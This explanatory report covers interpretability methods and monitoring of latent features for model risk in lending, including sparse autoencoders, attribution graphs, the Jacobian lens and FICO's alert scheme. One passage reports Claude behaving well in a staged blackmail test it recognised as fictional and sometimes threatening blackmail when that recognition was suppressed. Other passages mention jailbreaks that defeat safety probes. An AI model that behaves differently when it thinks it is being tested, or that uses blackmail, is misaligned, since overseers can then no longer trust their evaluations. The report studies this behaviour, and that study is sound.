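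A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This is again the difference between a concept being present in a model and being used by it, which ablation can test. If suppressing a concept changed the output in the expected way and left other behaviour the same, that would be good evidence that the model uses the concept. A firm would need to run that test for the concepts that matter to its own decisions, such as an applicant's race or income.

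The model also formed concepts that Guide Labs had not named in advance or trained it to learn. The company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of them, including British spelling, the word "you" across six languages and broken characters in text. A bank that used such a model could read the concepts on the developer's list, but it would still have to search for the rest.

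## Discovering latent features that nobody named

An analyst can test whether a model uses a feature, such as race or recent moves, only after thinking of that feature. To find features that nobody has thought of, the analyst has to start from the activations. This is easy in the lender's network, which has three hidden units. It is harder in a large language model, where a single layer produces thousands of numbers for every token and there may be dozens of layers.

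For several years, the most popular way to search those lists was to train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary. The analyst then tries to work out what each entry stands for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The analyst first runs a large amount of text through the language model and records the activations at one layer. Each token gives one list of activations, x. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a study of interpretability methods for finance, give the standard equations for what happens next:

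h = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec h

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + α ‖h‖₁

The first equation is the encoder. For each entry in the dictionary, it takes a weighted sum of x, adds a bias and sets any negative result to zero, as a hidden unit does. The results, h, are the activations of the candidate features. The dictionary normally has many more entries than x has numbers, so features that share units in the model can have separate entries.

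The second equation is the decoder. Each entry has an arrow in activation space, and the decoder multiplies each arrow by the entry's activation and adds up the results. The total, x′, is a reconstruction of x.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty equal to a constant, α, times the sum of the activations. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy x by using many entries at once, and those entries might be no easier to read than the original units. Designers also have to fix the length of the arrows. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double the length of every arrow, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

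The earlier example of two units that store three colours shows why the penalty helps. The arrows are (1, 0) for red, (−0.5, 0.87) for green and (−0.5, −0.87) for blue. Suppose the input is pure green, so x = (−0.5, 0.87), and α is 0.1. One dictionary has arrows that point in both directions along each unit's axis. Another has the three colour arrows.

| Dictionary | Activations needed | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
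|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows along the axes | 0.5 and 0.87 | 0 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Colour arrows | 1 (green) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both dictionaries reproduce x exactly, but the colour arrows need a smaller total activation. The same is true for blue, while for red the total activation is equal. Training therefore favours the colour arrows, although nobody specified the colours in advance. Training also makes the activations slightly too small. For green, an activation of 0.95 gives a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, compared with 0.1 for an activation of 1.

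The penalty can also produce features that the analyst didn't expect. Full red and full green light together make yellow, at the point (0.5, 0.87). To reproduce this point exactly, the three-entry dictionary needs activations of 1 for red and 1 for green, which gives a penalty of 0.2. A six-entry dictionary can include a separate arrow for yellow, which needs a single activation of 1 and gives a penalty of 0.1. The red entry then stays at zero for yellow inputs, even though the model represents yellow as the sum of its red and green arrows. An analyst who removed the red entry to see how much the model relies on red would miss every yellow case. The features that an autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on the size of its dictionary.

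### Giving the features labels

The entries in a trained autoencoder are numbered but have no names. To label an entry, an analyst usually collects the texts that activate it most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. The label might be "references to London".

In a second method, Tatsat and Shater had the model under study describe its own features. They gave it the prompt "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and raised one feature's activation at the X. When they raised feature 471 in Google's Gemma-2B, the model's answer described the credit or financial risk of an entity.

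A label is a hypothesis that researchers can test by using it to make predictions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports three such tests of labels for single neurons. The same tests work for dictionary entries.

- **Detection.** A judge model received a label and a passage, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
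- **Simulation.** A model used the label to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers removed the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For strong activations, it repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Writing.** A model used the label to write new text. Some of this text made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

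A vague label can pass detection more easily than any other test. Suppose a feature fires on text about missed payments, and its label is "personal finance". If only one random passage in a hundred concerns personal finance, a judge using this label will be right almost every time. But if all the passages concern personal finance and half of them mention missed payments, the judge can only guess. A lender should therefore test a label on passages that closely resemble those the feature fires on but don't make it fire.

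Labels of this kind also describe what makes a feature fire, which may differ from the feature's effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to output "John". It does this when a prompt asks about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when a prompt asks which apostle wrote one of the Gospels. The automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

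### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2024, Anthropic showed that the method worked on a large commercial model. Its researchers trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token. Many of the dictionary entries had recognisable meanings that held across languages, and some were also active on images.

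The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature could affect the model's output. It was weaker evidence of how the feature affects output in ordinary use, when its activation is far lower.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest dictionary. A lender that found no proxy in such a dictionary could not conclude that the model had none.

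### Linking features to an output

Some of the features that are active when a model produces an answer may have no effect on it, so a list of active features does not explain the answer. An attribution graph is meant to show which features do affect it. Each feature is a point in the graph, and the strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the slope of the second feature with respect to the first.

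For the declined applicant, the link from h1 to the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the link from h2 is 0.15. The link from h3 is zero, so the analyst can delete h3 and trace h1 and h2 back to the inputs. In the sum inside h1, credit use adds 0.9, missed payments add 0.6 and the bias subtracts 1.

In a language model, the researchers get the features from transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input. They fix the model's attention pattern, which controls how information moves between tokens, at its values for one prompt, so that the links between features become simple multiplications. They then delete the weak links so that a person can read the graph.

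Anthropic published graphs of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, recounts that the research traced multi-step reasoning, rhyme planning and circuits that several languages share. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which made it more likely to answer "Austin".

Each graph covers one prompt, and Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The graphs also describe the transcoders, which only approximate the model, so researchers have to confirm an important link by changing the feature in the original model.

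### Whether the discovered features are the model's own

If a dictionary listed the features a model really uses, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on identical data and changing only their random starting weights. For one block of neurons in Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with dictionaries of 131,000 entries shared only 30 per cent of their features.

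The pattern held across three language models, several layers and two text datasets. Autoencoders with the penalty described above were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

A feature that only one autoencoder finds may still be accurate. In the colour example, one autoencoder might describe an input as yellow and another as red plus green, and both would be right. But if a firm told its supervisor "our model has a feature for financial distress", the claim would be hard to defend if a second analyst repeated the work and didn't find that feature. The firm could train several autoencoders, keep the features that recur, and test them by ablation.

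A feature with a convincing label may not reflect anything the model learned. When researchers trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, the usual summary scores were often similar to those for trained networks. Text has structure, and some of it survives a random network, much as information about race did in the chest X-ray experiments. An autoencoder trained on a copy of the model with random weights is therefore a useful control.

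Another test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model performs. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million entries, the quality of the model's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

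The part that an autoencoder fails to reproduce could matter more to a firm than its size suggests. In the earlier case, h1 is 0.5 for only 200 of the lender's 10,000 applicants. Suppose that h2 is 0.5 for 4,000 of them and zero for the rest. The variance of h1 is about 0.005 and that of h2 is 0.06. An autoencoder that reproduced h2 perfectly and always gave the average value for h1 would explain 92 per cent of the variance in these two units. But if the lender's model used this reconstruction, it would give nobody a risk above 0.26, and the lender would approve every applicant it had declined. A firm should therefore count how many decisions change when it substitutes the reconstruction for the original values.

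In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoder features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations worked better than probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed about half the gap.

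This result is a good reason for a firm to use a probe when it knows what it is looking for and has labelled examples. The researchers who studied bias in hiring, for instance, found directions for race and sex without a dictionary. The comparison is less informative about discovery, because a probe can't find a property that nobody has labelled.

### The return to single neurons

Researchers had turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Cammarata recalls that when raters scored the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0 out of 14. A project at OpenAI that same year found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

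Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, is very different. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because they can do different jobs. Roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes many apparent mixtures to a neuron's job expanding during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

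These percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, the neuron that promotes "John" responds to two unrelated kinds of input but makes the same contribution in both cases, so it could be counted as having one job or two. Shone and Dunlap looked at contributions and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

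Tigges and colleagues tested whether a model needs most of its neurons at any moment. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of the many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent.

That figure makes the model seem easier to read than it is, because it leaves out a block that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included this block, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons. The absolute numbers are also large, with the biggest Gemma 3 model needing about 286,000 neurons for each token to stay within the same rise in error. An average rise of 2.9 per cent could also hide a large change in a few decisions, as the example with h1 showed.

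Other results support the use of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used them to trace circuits without first training an autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

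Neurons have a clear advantage for a firm that has to show its work to others. Two analysts who examine the same model will find the same neurons, and each can remove a neuron and see what changes. They may still disagree about how to label it, and they may miss features that are spread over many neurons, so the firm may still need directions and dictionaries.

### Translating activations into text

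Neurons and dictionary entries both leave the analyst with a long list of labels to combine. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes a paragraph instead. The tool uses two modified copies of the language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in words. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

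The two copies train together, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

where both errors are average squared errors. The tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this measure requires the text to be readable or true, since two networks could in principle agree on a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from normal language.

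The descriptions helped to diagnose a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were causally connected to the model's output. When the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to refer to a mouse. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

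The tool can reveal a user's sex or occupation when the context implies it, which would interest a lender looking for proxies. But its descriptions sometimes include false details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A lender could use these descriptions to decide what to test, but would be unwise to copy them into an adverse action notice.

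### Claude's internal workspace

Anthropic published a simpler way to get words out of activations in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The calculation is

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J x))

Here x is the activation at some layer. J is a table of slopes, averaged over 1,000 prompts, that measure how a small change in x affects the model's final layer. W is the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for each word, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one context.

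Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match.

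This is strong evidence that the model uses these patterns, because it comes from intervention. An outside commentary on the research includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

But the patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Likewise, swapping the "Spanish" pattern for the "French" one changed which language Claude named, but Claude still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue a Spanish text.

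Sorting loan applications into good and bad could be more like classifying sentiment than solving a puzzle. If so, a language model could rely on an applicant's race without "Black" or "white" ever appearing in the lens. The basic lens also covers only concepts whose names are a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards unreliable slopes and more often finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning. The words that appear in the lens are useful leads, but a firm can't conclude much from a word's absence.

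Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a model may behave better when a firm tests it on invented cases than when it handles real ones. In a staged scenario designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model behaved well. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The same problem could arise when a lender tests its model on artificial applications, although nobody has shown this for credit decisions.

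### Practical tools before complete explanation

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, the team announced that it was now concentrating more on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

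One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading its chain of thought may reveal less. The team also needs to investigate actual misbehaviour, including attacks by AI systems on real computers. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that tools that turn activations into text are more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

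Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress.

Two of the best-equipped teams in the field have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. Their decisions don't show that it is impossible, and Cammarata thinks its prospects have improved. But a bank should not plan on giving its supervisor a full account of a large language model's features in the near future.

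### A test in finance

Tatsat and Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, applied these methods to financial text. They describe their study as the first of its kind in finance, and Risk.net published a version of it in September 2026. For most experiments, they used ready-made autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, including one with 16,384 entries for Gemma-2B.

In the main experiment, Gemma-2B rated sentences about companies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. People had rated the same sentences by what they implied about a company's financial health or its ability to repay debt. Tatsat and Shater then raised the activation of feature 471, the credit-risk feature, and repeated the test.

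| Human rating and model's answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive, rated correctly | 654 | 953 |
| Very positive, rated "somewhat positive" | 769 | 473 |
| Neutral, rated "somewhat positive" | 132 | 36 |

Accuracy improved in all five categories. The experiment shows that changing the feature affects the ratings, but not that attention to credit risk caused the improvement. Most of the original errors in the table were "somewhat positive" ratings, so any change that made the model give that rating less often could have helped. Tatsat and Shater compare the altered model only with the unaltered one. Raising an unrelated feature by the same amount would have been a good control. The result also doesn't show how much the unaltered model relied on feature 471, because measuring that would require removing the feature.

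In another experiment, Tatsat and Shater looked for bias in loan applications. They wrote sentences with obvious bias, noted which features responded, and calculated their share of all active features. A sentence that called a single mother with irregular income high-risk scored 0.41, and one that blamed default rates among female entrepreneurs scored 0.36. Two neutral sentences about income and credit scores got 0.28 and 0.25.

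The biased sentences scored higher, but the study reports only five sentences, and a quarter of the features in the neutral ones also counted as bias-related. More importantly, the test detects only biased language in a text. It would not reveal that a model declines women more often if their applications contain no such language.

The study also shows that labels can be unreliable. Tatsat and Shater ranked the 15 features they had selected for financial text by average activation. A feature labelled as concerning medical conditions and cholesterol-lowering drugs came above one for financial markets, funds and investments. Either the label was wrong or the feature responded to something the label didn't cover.

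The study acknowledges that financial firms do not yet widely use these methods, and that the methods are hard to apply to very large models. It is best read as a demonstration that a bank's analysts can run the methods on a small open model. It does not establish whether the methods could support a particular credit decision.

### Why a firm can't do this with a rented model

Many firms use a language model by sending text to a vendor's computers and receiving text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few alternative words. Every method in this section needs more access to the model than that.

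| Method | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for a large collection of text |
| Neuron labels and ablation | Activations, and the ability to change them |
| Attribution graph | Activations, weights and slopes inside the model |
| Jacobian lens | Slopes from each layer to the last, and the model's final weights |
| Activation-to-text tool | Activations, and two copies of the model to train |

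The firm can't work out the missing numbers from the model's answers, no matter how many questions it asks, because two language models could have different latent features and still give the same answers. This happened with the two versions of the lender's network.

The firm could study an open model instead, but this would be weak evidence about the rented one. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model can find mostly different features, and models from different companies also differ in their training data and design. The firm could use the open model to scan applications for biased language, as Tatsat and Shater did, but this wouldn't show how the rented model treats those applications.

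*Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit* (Cao, 2026) suggests that the workspace research could matter for interpretability and governance at banks. A bank that rents Claude could benefit only if Anthropic ran the analysis on the bank's own cases or gave the bank access to the activations. The bank would also need enough detail to check the result, because Anthropic has an interest in a favourable one.

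Otherwise, a firm that needs this kind of evidence has to run an open-weight model on computers it controls. Researchers have released autoencoders for Gemma, activation-to-text tools for several popular open models, and code for the improved Jacobian lens. If the firm trains the model further on its own loan data, it can also compare each neuron before and after that training. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to find the neurons behind behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into open models. The comparison also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

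## Recording and monitoring latent features in a deployed model

A firm that runs its own model can find a latent feature and show by ablation that the model relies on it. A validator, an auditor or a court may want to check that claim years later, after the analyst who ran the test has left, so the firm needs to record enough for someone else to repeat it. The firm also needs to notice when the model or its applicants have changed so much that the old result no longer holds.

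### A record for h1

Suppose the made-up lender tested its network on 10,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B. Two thousand applicants used 0.9 of their credit limit and the rest used 0.3. Missed payments were 0.6 for 1,000 applicants and zero for the rest. Both values were high for 200 applicants, so h1 fired for 2 per cent of all applicants. Eighty of those 200 had also moved recently, and the lender declined only those 80. The lender's entry for h1 could look like this.

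| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and permitted use | Version 3, for personal loans only; fingerprint of the weights file attached |
| Location and formula | Hidden unit 1: h1 = max(0, u + d − 1); output weight 0.5 |
| Plain description | Credit use and missed payments add up to more than 1 |
| Evidence for the description | The formula, and four test cases: h1 is 0.5 at u = 0.9, d = 0.6; 0 at u = 0.9, d = 0; 0 at u = 0.3, d = 0.6; 0.5 at u = 0.5, d = 1.0 |
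| Ablation result | With h1 set to zero, all 80 declines become approvals and no approval becomes a decline. Risk falls by 0.005 on average and by 0.25 at most |
| Association with protected groups | Fires for 2.1% of group A and 1.9% of group B; association score below 0.001 |
| Expected firing rate | 2% of applicants; alert if a month's rate is below 1.6% or above 2.4% |
| Owner | A named analyst; approved by a named validator from another team |
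| Action after an alert | Loan officers review every case in which h1 fires until the owner finds the cause. Do not set h1 to zero |

Anyone with the model's weights and the 10,000 applications can set h1 to zero, recalculate the risks and count the reversed decisions. If they also get 80, that confirms the claim that the model relies on h1. The lender therefore has to keep the test applications, because a different sample could give a different count.

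The test cases also check whether the description is accurate. "Heavy use with missed payments" is a convenient name for h1, but in the fourth case h1 fires just as strongly for someone who uses only half their limit.

The lender should record each group's firing rate as well as the association score, because that score is always low for a rare feature. If all 200 people for whom h1 fired had belonged to group A, the score would still have been only 0.018. A firm with a threshold of 0.10 would not have flagged a feature that affected only one group.

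For a language model, a feature's location takes more space to record. It may be a direction with thousands of components, or a numbered entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Two autoencoders trained on the same data can find mostly different features, so an entry number such as 471 identifies a feature only within its own autoencoder, and the firm has to store that autoencoder too.

Writing such an entry for every feature of a large model would be impractical. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the new US guidance as "materiality-based", meaning that a bank puts the most effort into the models that matter most. A firm could apply the same principle within a model and write entries only for features whose removal, alone or in groups, reverses decisions.

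### What model cards and validation files leave out

Many developers publish a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, training data, performance and known limits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that such high-level details are less informative than full documentation from training and testing. A card for the lender's network might list its three inputs, give its accuracy for each group and warn against using it for business loans. A reader could not tell from the card that the network combines credit use with missed payments.

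A bank's validation file usually explains the model's design and choice of inputs, reports its accuracy on new data and compares it with an alternative model. It normally includes a stability check, which compares the distribution of each input with its distribution in the development data.

That check can miss a change in a latent feature. Suppose that a year later, 2,000 of 10,000 new applicants still use 0.9 of their limit and 1,000 still have missed payments, but 500 now have both. Neither input's distribution has changed, but h1 fires for 5 per cent of applicants instead of 2. If two in five of those applicants have moved recently, as before, declines rise from 80 to 200. The lender would probably notice the rise, but its input checks would not help explain it.

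### FICO's blockchain

FICO has built a monitoring scheme around this problem. FICO's *More Than an Audit Trail* argues that most firms check their inputs only periodically, and that measuring a model's performance reveals problems too late, when they may already have affected customers for weeks or months. A lender can immediately measure how often a feature fires, but it has to wait for loans to go bad before it can measure the model's performance.

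Under FICO's scheme, data scientists decide during development which latent features to watch. They specify how often each feature should fire, alone and together with others, and set the limits and severity of each alert. They store all this and the model's permitted uses in a blockchain, a kind of shared log. FICO does not release a model without these settings.

In production, a monitoring program reads the settings from the blockchain and checks the live model against them. If the model breaches a limit, the program alerts staff, who may change how they use the score, "cauterize" the feature (presumably switch it off), or fall back to another model. FICO's *Artificial Intelligence Explained* calls this last option "humble AI" and recommends keeping a safer model ready to take over.

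The blockchain also records how people built the model. In FICO's *How to Use Blockchain to Build Responsible AI*, Zoldi says that when a data scientist left, many banks used to delete their directories, and nobody could then say which code or data had produced the final model. FICO's log lists the scientists assigned to each task, the tests they ran and the managers who approved the results. An auditor could use the log to find out who approved a variable or which live models contain it.

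According to Global Finance's *Managing Internal AI Innovators*, FICO has used a blockchain for model development since 2017, and has one scientist build each model, a second check it and a third approve it. Zoldi says in CXOTalk's *AI Ethics and Responsible AI for Data Scientists* that FICO keeps checking in production whether latent features behave similarly across protected groups, using the same measures as in development. A lender can run this check only if it has data on which protected groups its applicants belong to.

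Setting limits before release is a good idea because it makes them harder to widen quietly after an inconvenient alert. The firm also has to test its planned response to an alert. If the lender responded by switching off h1, it would approve every applicant, so the sample entry forbids this. If the lender switched to a scorecard instead, its adverse action notices would have to give the scorecard's reasons, so it would need to log which model decided each application.

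### How often chance alone triggers an alert

FICO gives an example of its alert limits in which two latent features should fire together in 1 per cent of cases within a rolling one-hour window. A rate below 0.5 per cent or above 1.2 per cent raises an alert. The example shows how easily such limits can go wrong.

Even if nothing has changed, the rate varies from hour to hour. If cases are independent, its standard deviation is

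√[ p(1 − p) / n ]

where p is the expected rate and n is the number of cases. With 10,000 decisions an hour, this is about 0.1 percentage points, so the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the expected rate. The table gives the share of hours in which chance alone would breach each limit.

| Decisions an hour | Joint firings expected | Hours above 1.2% | Hours below 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
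| 10,000 | 100 | 2% | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 10 | 21% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% | 61% |

A firm making 10,000 decisions an hour, day and night, would get a false alarm about every two days. With 1,000 decisions an hour, it would get five or six false alarms a day. With 50, every hour would breach a limit, because no joint firings gives a rate of 0 per cent and a single one gives 2 per cent, both outside the limits. The same is true of any firm making fewer than 84 decisions an hour.

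The table probably understates the problem. With a rolling window, the rate can cross a limit at many points within each hour. Real cases also arrive in clusters, for instance when an advertisement attracts similar applicants. If clustering doubled the variance, the firm with 10,000 decisions would breach the upper limit in about 7 per cent of hours instead of 2. A model with 20 latent features also has 190 pairs of features. If every pair had the same expected rate and limits, that firm would average about four false alarms an hour even without clustering.

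Staff who receive several false alarms a day will soon stop investigating them. A firm can avoid this by choosing limits that suit its volume, or by using a longer window. A firm that makes 1,000 decisions an hour and uses a one-day window would get a false alarm from the upper limit on only about 0.1 per cent of days. A lender can usually wait a day, but a firm that monitors card fraud may not be able to.

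The sample entry for h1 assumes 10,000 applicants a month. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is then 0.14 percentage points, and the rate falls outside the limits of 1.6 and 2.4 per cent by chance alone in well under 1 per cent of months. However, these limits also make the alert less sensitive. If the true rate rose to 2.2 per cent, the lender would get an alert in only about one month in twelve.

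### What a tamper-proof log proves

Each entry in a blockchain contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. FICO uses a permissioned blockchain, in which only approved parties can take part. If one company controlled every copy, it could in principle alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, so an auditor would want someone outside the company to hold a copy, or at least a recent fingerprint. A firm could get much of the same protection without a blockchain by sending its auditor a fingerprint of its ordinary files every month.

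Such a log proves what someone recorded and when. For example, if the lender logs its choice of zero as the reference value before running an ablation, an auditor can see that the choice came before the official result. But the analyst might have tried several values privately before logging that one.

The log does not prove that an entry is true. If the analyst had wrongly written that h1 measures recent address changes, the blockchain would have preserved the mistake. Approval by a second and third scientist makes such a mistake less likely, but at FICO they all work for the same company. The only way to check the description is to run the test cases again.

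The auditor has to know that the model under test is the one that made the decisions. A fingerprint of the weights file helps, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The lender can store the fingerprint with each decision, and the auditor can recalculate it from the file.

### What makes a record out of date

Retraining can invalidate an entry even if the model still treats every applicant the same way. A new training run might produce a network in which h1 and h2 have swapped places, so a monitor set to read hidden unit 1 would now measure recent moves. The lender would get an alert if 40 per cent of applicants had moved recently, because the firing rate would jump from 2 to 40 per cent. But if the new unit also fired for 2 per cent of applicants, the lender would be monitoring the wrong feature without an alert.

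The lender can look for h1 in the new version by running the stored applications through both networks and comparing the activations. Sometimes no single unit will match, as in the equivalent network that replaced h1 with three other units, and the lender then has to start a new entry. Either way, it should repeat the ablation, because even a unit with the same formula may have a different output weight.

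This problem is harder for a firm that rents a model, because the vendor may replace the model without changing the product's name, and the firm has no weights from which to calculate a fingerprint. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the US guidance calls for validation and continuing monitoring of vendor models, and for documentation of any customisation. A contract could also give the firm the right to a fixed, dated version and to notice of any change.

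The firm can also submit the same test applications every day and compare the answers. Identical answers would not prove that the latent features were the same, and answers can differ even when the vendor has changed nothing. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three open language models several times on the same texts, changing only how many texts the computer processed at once, which slightly alters how it rounds its calculations. In bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, two runs had diverged by the twentieth token in 25 per cent of cases. The firm should therefore compare decisions instead of wording, and first measure how much the decisions vary when nothing has changed.

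The population can also drift, as it did when more applicants had both heavy credit use and missed payments. An alert about h1 would show that the applicants had changed, but not that the model had become wrong, since these applicants might be riskier and the extra declines justified.

Conversely, h1 might continue to fire for 2 per cent of applicants even though a new debt-relief scheme had made them no more likely to default than anyone else. FICO has patented a monitor that compares a model's latent behaviour with specified behaviour and, separately, a measure of how poorly a data source fits a model's latent features. A lender could not tell from either one alone that h1 had stopped predicting default. It would also need repayment data.

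### Monitors for live language models

Some developers already read activations while a language model is in use. Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes add little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors appeared to fall further when the language model judged the 8 per cent of cases in which the probe was least certain, though the size of this improvement was highly uncertain.

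The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because they averaged scores across tokens. Suppose a probe scores each harmful token 4 and each harmless one −1, and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. A prompt with 50 harmful and 50 harmless tokens averages 1.5. If the same 50 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.98 and the probe misses them. Kramár and colleagues improved the results by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average, but they did not fully solve the problem for long conversations or for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

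A lender could make the same mistake if it validated a probe on one-page applications and then used it on files with two years of bank statements. The lender's record should state what kind of input it tested the probe on.

These misuse probes only have to detect harmful requests. A lender would also need to know whether its model uses the feature a probe detects, so it would have to run ablations on a sample of live cases.

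Khatri's main experiment measured how often a probe's classification changes for purely numerical reasons. Khatri trained 768 probes to detect spam or the sentiment of film reviews, and varied the number format and how many texts the computer processed together. When the probe was applied to the end of the prompt, 0.076 per cent of classifications changed. When it was applied to text that the model was generating, 2.8 per cent changed, mostly because the text itself had changed. At those rates, about 8 and 280 of 10,000 loan applications, respectively, would be classified differently.

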